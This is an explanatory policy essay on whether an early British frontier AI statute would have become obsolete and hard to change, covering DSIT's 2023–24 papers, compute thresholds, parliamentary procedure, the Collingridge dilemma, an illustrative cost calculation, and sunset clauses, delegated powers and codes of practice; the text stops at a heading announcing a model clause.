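# Would an early frontier AI law have gone out of date? The lock-in argument and the replies to it

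## Britain's choice in 2023 and the kinds of law it could have made

Frontier AI is a policy term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT. Only a few companies can afford to build them. During 2023 the British government considered whether those companies needed a law of their own. It chose to wait, partly because rules written so early might soon be out of date and hard to change. The European Union and some American states did write rules, so researchers can now examine how such rules have aged.

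### From the white paper to the February 2024 response

On 29 March 2023 ministers presented to Parliament *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of government plans) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. DSIT planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation. It reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, contrasted a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same technology giving medical advice.

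DSIT left room for a small statute. After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to put regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that they were applying the principles well enough without it. Because that duty would have fallen on regulators, a company training a new frontier model would have had no new obligation under it.

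Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned about the dangers of AI in a speech at the Royal Society in London (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He also said that the only people testing these systems for safety were the companies developing them, and that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework".

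Sunak chose "not to rush to regulate". He said that, as a matter of principle, there should be a presumption in favour of encouraging innovation. He also raised a practical problem, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The government would build up its own expertise instead. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models.

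He spoke on 26 October 2023, a week before the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. Seven frontier companies had published their safety policies beforehand, at Donelan's request, and leading developers pledged to give the new Institute priority access to their systems. All of this was voluntary. If the Institute found a dangerous capability in a model, it would raise it with the developer and work with existing regulators, but it had no power of its own to stop a release.

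Some outside observers thought a domestic law would achieve little. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that strict British rules on developing AI, as opposed to using it, could push developers abroad or leave them behind foreign competitors. Domestic control would then only gain time, which would be valuable if somebody used it well. They made a possible exception for existential threats from artificial general intelligence. Their objection would apply even to a law that never went out of date.

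On 6 February 2024 the government replied to comments on its white paper. The reply, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), has the same title as the white paper but takes a different position on frontier AI. DSIT accepted that regulating AI by use could miss significant risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, because a flaw in one model might cause harm across many sectors and no single regulator's remit covered such a model. DSIT expected that every country would eventually want binding rules on these systems, but it declined to make any yet, arguing that early rules could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation.

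Pinsent Masons' *AI laws inevitable but not right for today, says UK government*, a law firm's report, sharply contrasted the government's approach with the EU's AI Act. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported warnings from people in the technology sector that Britain urgently needed new laws. Britain has not since passed a frontier AI law, and a bill expected in late 2024 was delayed, according to RPC's *UK AI regulation*, a guide by another law firm.

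### What an early statute would have contained

The government published no draft bill on frontier AI in 2023, so any account of the law it might have passed is partly a reconstruction. DSIT's response is a good guide, though, because the department described the rules it expected to want later and listed the questions it had yet to settle. A frontier AI statute would have needed a definition of who is covered, a threshold, a set of duties and an enforcer.

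The definition would have been hard to write into law. DSIT meant to cover developers of general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That wording is clear enough in a policy paper, but a court applying it in a statute would have to decide what date "today" refers to. If it means the day Parliament passed the Act, the threshold stays at the level of 2023 or 2024, and more and more models meet it as the technology improves. If it means the day somebody applies the Act, the threshold rises with the field, and a developer cannot be sure before finishing a model whether the law will cover it. DSIT also left out highly capable narrow models, such as those built for biology, but acknowledged that it might need to include them later.

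A threshold lets a company check for itself whether the definition applies to it. DSIT wanted "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly as AI advanced, and suggested starting with two indicators, the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's results on tests of risky capabilities.

DSIT mentioned duties covering transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and action against misuse and unfair bias. It saw an emerging consensus on the need to explore testing the most powerful models before release. It left open whether a law should ever require a developer to pause.

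The least settled question was who would enforce the law. DSIT said that the AI Safety Institute "is not a regulator", and DSIT was still asking what new powers enforcement might need and whether civil or criminal liability should change. An Act passed in 2023 would have had to give enforcement to a body not designed for it or create a new one.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

Training compute, the first of DSIT's two indicators, is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers with decimal points. To estimate a model's training compute, one multiplies the number of chips by the operations that each chip performs per second and by the number of seconds that training lasts. Suppose that 10,000 chips each perform $10^{15}$ operations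 a second for a million seconds, which is about eleven and a half days. The total is

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 10^{6} = 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

a 1 with 25 zeros after it. (Chip makers also quote FLOPS, with a capital S, which means operations per second. That is a speed, whereas training compute is a total.)

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. It works like the weight above which a British driver needs an extra licence to drive a lorry. Weight is an imperfect guide to danger, but it is easy to measure before the journey starts, and heavier vehicles tend to do more damage. Training compute has the same appeal. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while capabilities can be tested only once there is a model.

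A compute threshold also shares the weight limit's weakness. If engineers learned to build light lorries that did as much damage as heavy ones, the weight limit would miss them. DSIT expected AI to improve through more compute, more data and more efficient algorithms, and a more efficient algorithm can give the same capability for fewer operations. A fixed threshold could therefore start to miss the models it was meant to catch. DSIT claimed only that its two indicators together could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being.

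### Acts and regulations

How quickly anyone could correct such a number depends on whether it is in primary or secondary legislation. Primary legislation consists of Acts of Parliament, or statutes. Secondary legislation, also called delegated legislation, consists mostly of regulations that ministers make under powers given by an Act.

An Act starts as a bill, which both Houses must approve before it receives Royal Assent. A government bill must first win a slot in the legislative programme, and the UK government's *Guide to making legislation* (2013) describes bidding for one as the first step in the process. Parliament has no fixed timetable for bills, but it customarily leaves gaps between their stages, which the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* sets out. The Commons leaves two weeks before the first main debate, about a week before the detailed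 examination in committee, and another week before the House considers the result. The Lords usually leaves a fortnight between comparable stages. The gaps alone add up to roughly ten weeks.

Real bills take longer, since committees need time and the two Houses may send amendments back and forth. UK Parliament lists one recent bill that took nearly ten months, from its introduction on 14 May 2025 to Royal Assent on 5 March 2026, and another that took just under five, from 4 December 2025 to 29 April 2026. Parliament can move much faster. It passed the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 in a single day, though the Institute for Government warns that this kind of haste means weaker scrutiny and more legal errors. A general election can also stop a bill from becoming law, and ten bills were dropped when Parliament dissolved in 2024.

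Regulations skip most of this. The Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation*, a guide by a charity that studies Parliament, describes four procedures, two of which are used most often. Under the usual form of the negative procedure, a minister signs the regulations into law and then lays them before Parliament, by convention at least 21 days before they take effect. They stay in force unless either House votes them down within 40 days, and the government does not have to find time for such a vote in the Commons. Under the usual form of the affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft and cannot sign it until the Commons, and normally the Lords as well, have approved it. Approval normally takes four to six weeks.

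Neither procedure gives Parliament much control over regulations. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* explains that affirmative regulations normally go to a committee of 16 to 18 MPs, who debate them for at most 90 minutes, and that the full House then votes without further debate. Except in rare cases, MPs and peers can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and they almost never reject them. The Hansard Society counted 16 rejections between 1950 and June 2022, and none by the Commons since 1979. Courts can also strike down regulations that go beyond the minister's power.

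The parent Act sets which procedure applies, according to *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, a part of Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary practice. Parliament can also grant a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers amend an Act itself by regulations. Such powers are sometimes alarming, but the Hansard Society points out that ministers need one even to update a name in a statute.

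A British frontier AI law in 2023 could have taken several quite different forms. Parliament might have written the definition, the compute threshold and every duty into the Act, so that any later change would need another bill. It might have put the main duties and the enforcer in the Act and left the threshold to regulations. Or it might have passed a skeleton bill, leaving ministers to set most of the substance in regulations as they learned more. The white paper's duty on regulators would have been a much smaller law than any of these.

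### Obsolescence and lock-in

The worry about legislating early conflates obsolescence and lock-in, which can occur separately. Obsolescence means that a rule no longer fits the technology it was written for. Lock-in means that a rule, or the absence of one, stays in place because changing it is slow, costly or opposed.

Suppose Parliament had set a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in early 2024, and two years later developers could reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation. The threshold would be obsolete, since dangerous models could fall well below it. If the number were in regulations and a minister acted promptly, Parliament could approve a new one in four to six weeks, and few models would escape the law in that time. If the number were in the Act and ministers had no power to amend it, the department would have to secure parliamentary time for a new bill and then wait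 perhaps five or ten months more for it to pass.

Lock-in does little damage unless the rules also go out of date. A duty on developers to publish their safety policies could stay unchanged in law for twenty years without doing much harm if it still made sense. The argument against an early law therefore holds only if the rules would have gone out of date and stayed that way long enough to matter. How long that is depends on the pace of the technology. A ten-month delay in updating a rule is tolerable if the rule goes out of date once a decade, but much less so if a new generation of models arrives every few months.

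The four to six weeks in Parliament are only the minimum delay. Before they begin, someone in government has to notice that the number is wrong, settle on a better one, draft the regulations and usually consult the companies that will have to comply, some of which may prefer the old number. A minister who has the power to change the rule may still leave it unchanged.

In October 2023 Sunak asked how to write a law for something that the government did not understand. His question does not quite fit under either heading, because such a law may be wrong on its first day, before the technology has changed. This is not obsolescence, but lock-in makes it worse in the same way, since a mistake does far less harm if Parliament can correct it quickly.

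## The case for waiting: early rules would be wrong and hard to undo

The case for waiting depends on the claims that an early law would probably be wrong and that Parliament would take years to correct it. British ministers, members of the House of Lords and the governor of California all argued for some part of this in 2023 and 2024. They said much more about why the rules would be wrong than about why nobody would fix them.

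### What the advocates of waiting argued

In the March 2023 white paper, DSIT objected to "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses". It wrote that such requirements could hold back innovation and reduce the government's "ability to respond quickly" to later advances. The second objection is about lock-in, since DSIT thought ministers could change course sooner through guidance than under a statute.

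DSIT also avoided legal definitions of particular technologies, because rigid definitions "can quickly become outdated and restrictive". It judged specific regulation of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "premature", mainly because regulation might stifle innovation and slow adoption. It did float a statutory duty to report models above a certain size, measured by training compute. But it recognised that this rule might become outdated, since training compute would be a poorer guide to who had access to powerful models if developers increasingly released theirs openly.

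By February 2024 DSIT accepted that binding rules would come eventually, but in paragraph 76 of its response it argued against making them yet. Binding measures introduced too soon, it wrote, "even if highly targeted", could fail to address the risks, "quickly become out of date", or stifle innovation. By then DSIT had in mind rules for only a small number of developers, so it could no longer object that a law would burden the whole economy. But it didn't explain in paragraph 76 why an outdated rule would stay in force. It came closer in the executive summary, where it wrote that acting before it understood the risks would leave the government "unable to adapt quickly to emerging risks", though it did not explain how a law would have that effect.

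DSIT also set conditions for legislating, but no date. Ministers would first have to conclude that voluntary measures would not work with every relevant company, that existing legal powers could not fill the gap, and that they had found rules that would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. Computer Weekly later reported that the government had repeated its commitment not to legislate until it fully understood the evidence on risks and how to mitigate them. That standard is demanding because DSIT expected the technology to keep improving rapidly.

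Sunak had proposed the same sequence on the day of his October 2023 speech. Asked about regulation, he said the government should "first build the understanding" and move to something more practical once it knew exactly what it was dealing with, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published four days before DSIT's response, took a similar line. It advised against "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" because "the technology is too new, the uncertainties too high" and the risk of accidentally stifling innovation too great. Some of the inquiry's 41 expert witnesses had criticised the EU's AI Act as too prescriptive and likely to become obsolete as general-purpose systems changed. The report's example of a law that aged badly was the Red Flag Act of 1865, under which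 early motor vehicles could travel only behind a person on foot with a warning flag. Its example of too much caution in regulating was the seatbelt, which dates from 1885 but was not compulsory for drivers until 1983.

The committee opposed a long statute on one kind of AI, but it did not rule out a short Act, and it left wider AI legislation outside its inquiry. Unlike the government, which preferred to have no binding rules on developers, it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It called relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "naïve".

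California came much closer to passing a law in 2024, when its legislature approved SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* put the threshold at a cost of at least $100 million and $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "adaptability is critical" when lawmakers regulate "a technology still in its infancy". He thought that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

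This is a fairly good argument that the bill would have gone out of date. But Newsom did not claim that SB 1047 would be hard to amend, and the bill included a clause for updating the threshold. He also was not arguing for waiting in general. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he said the state should adopt safety protocols, but he wanted a different law based on better evidence.

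### How a rule becomes fixed

None of these advocates explained in detail how a poor rule would survive once people knew it was poor. At least four things could keep it in place.

The most familiar obstacle to correcting an early law is a lack of parliamentary time. A department that has just had one AI Act will struggle to win a slot for another, and few voters will press their MP for a technical change such as a new definition of a frontier model. Reopening an Act also lets MPs and peers propose other changes to it, which may put ministers off starting.

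Parliament's slowness does not fully justify waiting, though, because it would delay a later law as well as the repair of an early one. In the white paper, DSIT cited Parliament's "reliable ability to introduce targeted measures", for example by amending existing legislation, as a reason to put off deciding who should be liable for harm from AI. If Parliament can reliably do that, it can amend an early AI Act too. Anyone arguing for waiting therefore has to show that what people do once a law is in force makes it harder to change than it was to pass.

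Developers spend money to comply with a rule, which can give them a reason to resist changes to it. Suppose that an Act in 2024 had covered models above $10^{25}$ FLOP and required a particular set of tests. Each developer above the line would have hired staff and built its procedures around those tests, and would have had to pay again if Parliament changed them. A company that has already paid may even come to like the rule, since a new rival would face the same bill. The Communications and Digital Committee noted that data protection law had shown how uniform rules can burden small businesses disproportionately. It also warned that developers of open models, which anyone can download, and of closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. A rule can gain defenders in much the same way as a technology does. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*,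 argues that groups with an interest in a technology's survival grow up around it and then obstruct attempts to control it.

Lock-in is probably worse for rules that have become too weak than for rules that are too burdensome. If a rule is expensive and pointless, the companies that pay for it will complain, and ministers will learn of the problem early. But when an obsolete threshold leaves dangerous models outside the law, the developers of those models have no reason to point it out.

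Regulators and courts also make an early law harder to change. A regulator writes guidance around the words of an Act, hires people who can measure what the Act requires it to measure, and starts investigations that depend on the Act's definitions. Courts then interpret those definitions. A ruling on what "today's most advanced models" meant, for instance, would have bound lower courts and shaped companies' plans. A later amendment would make the meaning uncertain again, so lawyers might reasonably prefer to keep an imperfect definition they understand.

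Other countries may also copy the rule. If several governments adopt the same wording and companies design their compliance around it, a country that changes its own text loses the benefit of matching the others. DSIT hoped that Britain could "set global norms" for regulating foundation models (its term for general-purpose models such as LLMs). If it had succeeded, any mistakes in those norms would have spread too. This seems the weakest of the four mechanisms in Britain's case. Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management whose comments appear in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), argued that companies want to comply with one global standard, that the EU's AI Act was setting it, and that Britain's own choice was irrelevant to most of them. If he was right, few governments would have copied a British Act, and Parliament could have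 changed it with little disruption abroad.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the last three explain why fixing a law might be harder than passing one. But they do not show how many years a bad rule would last.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the value of keeping options open

The problem that ministers described is known in technology policy as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

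Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have predicted air pollution, the effects of lead in petrol or the changes to social life. By the time he wrote, those effects were easy to see, but the car had become difficult to change because so many other technologies depended on it and would have had to change too.

On its own, this dilemma favours neither legislating nor waiting. Ministers who wanted to wait were relying on its early half. The late half counts against them, since a government that holds off until it understands a technology may find that it can no longer do much about it. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries described both dangers to the Lords committee. She thought that moving quickly risks poor rules with chilling effects, while waiting for harms to appear may mean years of work on an overly complex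 regime that tries to unpick entrenched business models. She recommended stronger strategic direction from government, with measures to prevent harm in advance.

Collingridge thought that early in a technology's development, decision makers cannot attach useful probabilities to its consequences and do not even know all the possible ones. As a way out, he proposed that they stop trying to pick the best outcome and prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that somebody would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and could fix it at little expense. He treated this as equivalent to the advice to "keep your future options open".

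That advice seems to favour waiting. A government can pass a frontier AI law later, but once it has passed one, it cannot give companies back the time they spent complying or erase the judgments of its courts. Waiting also lets a government learn more before it legislates, provided that somebody is collecting the information. DSIT described its voluntary agreements with AI companies as a way to "test and learn what works", and the AI Safety Institute existed partly to do that learning. The delay is useful only if the lessons might lead ministers to write a different Act in 2026 from the one they would have written in 2024.

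Keeping options open also has drawbacks, as Collingridge admitted, and he called time a "powerful closer of options". Croy thought that Collingridge had left himself no way to judge whether flexibility was worth these drawbacks. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or the harm from not monitoring it. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, money spent on making them easy to correct is wasted. When a problem is pressing, committing to a course and accepting less flexibility can be just as reasonable as keeping options open.

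Croy also argued that every decision closes some options and opens others, so none simply leaves more open than the rest. He thought the useful question was whether the remaining options are the ones people will want. By not legislating, the British government kept the option of writing a better Act later but gave up the information that a statutory reporting duty would have brought it in the meantime. Croy concluded that prediction improves by degrees, and that arguments for flexibility always depend on some ability to predict. That suits the position in 2023 better than the comparison with 1908 does, because officials had seen several generations of models and could make rough guesses about the next one.

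### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows which guesses matter most. The numbers in it are illustrative: nobody has measured them, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose that Parliament passes an early law. With probability $p$ the rule misfits the technology, and it then stays unrepaired for $T$ years. In each of those years it costs $L$ in wasted compliance and lost innovation. It also gives no protection against the harm that frontier AI does, which is $H$ a year. If the rule fits, it prevents the harm and costs nothing. The expected loss from legislating early is

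$$p \times T \times (L + H).$$

If the government waits instead, the country suffers the harm for $W$ years until a good law arrives, for a loss of $W \times H$.

Let $p$ be 0.6, $L$ 5, $H$ 4, $T$ 4 and $W$ 2. The early law loses $0.6 \times 4 \times (5 + 4) = 21.6$, and waiting loses $2 \times 4 = 8$. On these numbers the government should wait. Dividing both losses by $H$ gives a simpler test, in which waiting is better whenever

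$$p \times T \times \left(1 + \frac{L}{H}\right) > W.$$

The left side is 5.4 here, so the government could wait a little over five years before the early law became the better choice. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Change to the example | Loss from early law | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 8 | Waiting |
| The government repairs the rule after one year | 5.4 | 8 | Early law |
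| The government waits six years | 21.6 | 24 | Early law |
| The yearly harm is 40 | 108 | 80 | Waiting |
| The yearly harm is 40 and a misfitting rule still prevents half of it | 60 | 80 | Early law |
| The later law also misfits, with probability 0.4, for four years | 21.6 | 22.4 | Early law |

Even at a yearly harm of 40, waiting is better in this example, because a rule that prevents nothing is no better than no rule, however large the harm. If the country legislates early, it can expect 2.4 years of a useless rule ($0.6 \times 4$), against two years without a rule if it waits. Once a misfitting rule does some good, a large harm favours the early law. For example, a threshold that missed a few dangerous models and caught the rest would be a misfit in this sense but still worth having.

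The formula is simplified in several ways that favour the early law. It leaves out the cost of complying with a rule that fits, and the time the first bill would take to go through Parliament, perhaps five to ten months. It counts the full harm for every year of waiting, as if the companies' voluntary commitments achieved nothing. It also holds the yearly harm constant, although DSIT expected the models to become more capable. In the example, a misfitting rule lasts four years and the wait only two, so a harm that grew each year would add more to the early law's loss than to the loss from waiting.

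Other assumptions make waiting look better than it is. A misfitting rule is assumed to be useless from its first day, but a rule that becomes obsolete has usually worked for a while first. $W$ is assumed to be short and known in advance, which would not hold if waiting itself became harder to end. $T$ is assumed to be four years, but a delegated power that let ministers change the rule by regulations could bring it below about a year and a half, the point at which the early law becomes the better choice.

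The most generous assumption is probably that a law passed later would fit at once. If the later law could also misfit, and would also take four years to repair, waiting in this example is better only if the delay cuts the chance of a misfit from 0.6 to below about 0.38. Whether two years would do that depends on why the early law was likely to be wrong. If the cause was ignorance, the government could use the time to study the models, and the later law should be better. If the cause was the speed of change, waiting helps only once the technology slows down, because a law passed in 2026 would start going out of date in 2026. In paragraph 76 DSIT listed failing to address the risks and going out of date together, as if waiting would fix both, but waiting helps much more with ignorance than with rapid change.

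### The objection that AI was already well enough understood

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, also disputed the idea that we do not understand AI and its impacts. In the same set of University of Oxford comments, published on the day of Sunak's speech, he called it "overly bleak" and wrote that it ignored a great deal of recent research explaining how AI works and mapping its greatest social and ethical risks. If he was right, $p$ was lower than ministers supposed, and they had less to learn by waiting.

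Mittelstadt also thought Sunak had the order backwards. He argued that governments should decide, based on society's values, how companies must design and use AI, and companies should adapt. A government that waits to see what the technology does lets the private sector determine what can be regulated, which he compared to "the tail wagging the dog". He pointed to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, an EU law with rules on automated data processing, and to laws against discrimination. Both set expectations for technologies their drafters had never seen, so lawmakers can write rules of this kind without forecasting what a model will be able to do.

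The best reply starts by conceding much of this. Mittelstadt was mostly concerned with known risks, and he listed privacy, data protection and copyright among the laws that AI companies might be breaking. Lawmakers knew enough to regulate those risks. But a frontier AI law would have targeted dangerous capabilities in models nobody had yet built, and there was strong evidence that these were poorly understood. In its white paper, DSIT noted that researchers had no consensus on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even how capable they are. DSIT had an interest in saying so, since it did not want to legislate. But the Communications and Digital Committee, which did want mandatory tests, also reported that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser told the committee that AI did not yet have tests equivalent to even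 the first stage of a medical trial.

Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford professor of engineering, warned more generally in the same comments as Mittelstadt that extrapolation often gives results no better than random. He therefore doubted that anyone could gain much by thinking about long-term risks without data, which is also not much of an argument for delaying a frontier law. He wanted researchers to study existing harms first, such as the dangerous behaviour of robotaxis in San Francisco, and thought regulation might be necessary if the companies would not share their data.

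Starting from values would not have solved the drafting problem either. A court can decide whether an employer rejected a woman because of her sex, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a developer had met a duty to make a frontier model safe until somebody could say which tests the model had to pass. An Act passed in 2023 would have had to specify tests that did not exist or require a regulator to invent them.

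This reply does not work against duties to disclose. Parliament could have required developers to publish a safety policy, or to report that they were training a very large model, without predicting what the model could do. Seven companies had already published their policies at Donelan's request, and reports on training would have helped ministers gain the understanding they were waiting for. For duties like these, both $p$ and $L$ are probably small. With $p$ at 0.2, $L$ at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the early law loses 4 and waiting still loses 8. However, a bare duty to publish would prevent less harm than the formula assumes for a law that fits.

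## The case for legislating early: a statute can be written to change

The case for waiting depends on a bad rule staying in force for years. Supporters of an early law can reply that Parliament has much control over how long a rule lasts when it passes the Act. It can give the law an expiry date, require ministers to review it, let them change parts of it by regulations, or state the duties broadly and leave the detail to guidance that a regulator can rewrite. If those tools work, a government that fears lock-in should put its effort into drafting.

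### What DSIT had in mind

DSIT held something close to this view. In paragraph 73 of its February 2024 response, it proposed "dynamic thresholds" for training compute and capability tests, and said a range of them might be needed. Thresholds that only another Act could change would not be dynamic, so DSIT must have expected ministers or a regulator to have the power to change them.

Yet three paragraphs later DSIT warned that binding measures could quickly go out of date. It may have thought that it knew how to keep thresholds current but not duties. Box 5 of the response, which lists questions for further work, suggests this. The questions about thresholds are fairly narrow, such as whether compute was a useful proxy for now if thresholds stayed dynamic. On duties, DSIT was still asking which ones to impose, how to make them "flexible but clear", and how to give companies certainty while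 keeping the rules adaptable. These questions suggest that DSIT did not think statutes were inevitably rigid.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Parliament renews it. Parliament uses one when it wants to reconsider a law's merits after a fixed period, according to the UK Parliament glossary entry *Sunset clause*. A House of Commons rule (2022), whose earliest version dates from 1811, requires a bill to state the exact duration of any temporary law in a separate clause or subsection.

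Renewal is usually quick. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018), which examines counter-terrorism laws, the Secretary of State typically lays an order before Parliament under the affirmative or the negative procedure.

The expiry date limits how long a bad rule can last, but that may still be several years. If an AI Act expired after five years and its threshold became obsolete in the first, the threshold could stay wrong for four more. The renewal order would not fix it, because Parliament cannot amend an order. Ministers would need a new bill or a separate power to amend the Act.

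Parliament has also renewed laws with very little scrutiny. In 2003 four peers, including the minister, spoke in the Lords debate on whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. Thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the measures that replaced that Act. Members complained that they lacked the facts to decide. Baroness Neville-Jones said in 2009 that she could not support a change after a debate "uninformed about the current terrorist threat". In 2016 the MP Richard Arkless said he had expected to hear how the measures had worked over the previous five years, but had not.

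The Coronavirus Act 2020 contained several sunset clauses. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) reports that people saw them as essential for limiting how long the government kept its radical new powers, but questions whether they are an adequate safeguard.

A law can also expire while the country still needs it. The Retained EU Law Bill of 2022 would have ended, on 31 December 2023, most of the EU rules that Britain had kept after Brexit, unless ministers acted to save them. The law firm Browne Jacobson reported warnings from opposition parties, trade unions and business leaders that the government could not properly review about 4,000 pieces of legislation in time. Ministers gave way and removed the sunset, which *Retained EU Law*, by the law firm Freshfields, calls the most significant change in the bill's later stages. A single AI Act would take far less work to review, but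 it could still lapse by accident if a minister missed the date or an election delayed its renewal.

### Review clauses

A review clause requires somebody to examine a law by a set date and report on it, but the law continues whatever the report concludes. Officials seem to prefer review clauses to sunset clauses. In the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021), Susanna McGibbon, the head of the Government Legal Department, described a statutory review as an alternative to a sunset clause in regulations, and said departments and ministers choose between them. The government told the committee that it had moved away from sunset clauses in regulations. It had never been very keen on them in practice. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, a Cabinet Office minister told the Commons in 2003 that the government was committed to sunset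 clauses "where appropriate", but that his own department had put none in its legislation since 1997.

The committee thought that expiry dates encouraged departments to stay vigilant, and found the officials' reasons for avoiding them unconvincing. An expiry date gives a minister a reason to act that a review lacks. A reviewer may need several months to gather evidence, and the minister can then do nothing. A stronger clause requires the minister, by a fixed date, either to propose a change or to tell Parliament why the law doesn't need one.

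Reviews and expiry dates probably work best together. In a publication on emergency laws, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy treats reviews as central to whether a sunset clause is effective, although it also finds that emergency laws are difficult to review. In the terrorism debates, for example, MPs had the power to let the law lapse, but nobody had given them a recent account of what it had done.

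### Delegated powers

Parliament has to delegate a power if it wants a minister to be able to change a threshold without a new bill, because an expiry date or a review cannot change one. *Democracy Denied?* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, quotes the 1993 first report of the committee's predecessor, which accepted that Parliament would face "impossible burdens" if every change of detail needed new legislation.

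The drafters of the Act decide what the minister may change, which factors the minister must consider, whom the department must consult and which procedure applies. Approval under the usual affirmative procedure takes the four to six weeks already described. An Act can also allow a faster version, which officials call "made affirmative". The minister signs the regulations into law first, and they lapse unless both Houses approve them within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. If a more efficient training method suddenly put dangerous models below the threshold, a minister could use this procedure to lower the threshold in a day.

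That speed reduces parliamentary scrutiny. By July 2021 ministers had used the made affirmative procedure for 87 of the 461 coronavirus instruments they had laid before Parliament, and they revoked several of them before Parliament had debated them, according to the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's report. A frontier AI Act could reserve the procedure for emergencies and use the slower one for routine changes.

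The threshold could be set in regulations, or in the Act with a Henry VIII power to amend it. A minister could change it equally fast either way. Henry VIII powers have a bad reputation, and an official inquiry in 1932 wanted ministers to justify them "up to the hilt". But Dame Elizabeth Gardiner, then the government's most senior legislative drafter, told the Delegated Powers Committee that they sometimes produce the clearest law. If a minister can amend a list of bodies or a financial limit in the Act itself, anyone reading the Act sees the current version.

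The committee has even asked for such a power. The Domestic Abuse Bill left the definition of a "specified offence" entirely to regulations, and the committee wanted a list in the bill with a power to update it by affirmative regulations. The government refused. The same approach would suit a compute threshold well, because Parliament could debate the first number and a minister could change it later.

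If ministers could change only the threshold's number, they would still be stuck with the same measure. DSIT acknowledged in its response that highly capable systems might one day use a different technology from today's foundation models. Training compute might then be a poor measure of danger, however often ministers updated the figure. The power therefore has to cover what the threshold measures, which makes it broader and harder to get through the Lords. Ministers may also choose not to use the power once they have it.

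### Broad duties and codes of practice

Duties are harder to keep current than numbers. One solution is for the Act to set a broad duty, such as taking reasonable steps to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A regulator then writes a code of practice describing steps that would meet the duty. The code can refer to technical standards, which specify how to carry out a test or measure a result. When researchers develop a better test, the regulator consults on a new version of the code, and Parliament does not have to amend the Act.

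DSIT had some of the material for a first code in 2023. Before the Bletchley summit, the government published a guide to nine emerging safety processes, including testing models for risks, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and sharing information with government. DSIT said it would update the guide by the end of 2024. Developers had no duty to follow it, but a statute could have required them to follow the next version.

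A code of practice can be too weak, because developers may ignore it if it is only advice, or too strong, because a code that everyone must obey is law that Parliament has not approved. The Delegated Powers Committee lists codes of practice among the devices that can become "disguised legislation". It distinguishes guidance that people may ignore, guidance that they must have regard to and guidance that they must follow. It wants Parliament to scrutinise guidance that people must by statute have regard to, because they are expected to follow it unless they have cogent reasons not to. It considers mandatory guidance a contradiction in terms.

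People can also mistake guidance for law. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee pointed out that during the first Covid lockdown, official guidance limited people to one form of exercise a day, although the regulations did not. An AI developer reading a code would need to know which parts it could depart from.

The Delegated Powers Committee recommended that both Houses approve the first version of the Digital Economy Bill's guidelines on setting financial penalties, with the negative procedure for revisions. The same approach would work well for an AI code, because Parliament would get a proper say at the start and later changes could be quick.

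### A model clause

A frontier AI Act could combine the four tools in a fairly short clause. In plain words, it might read like this:

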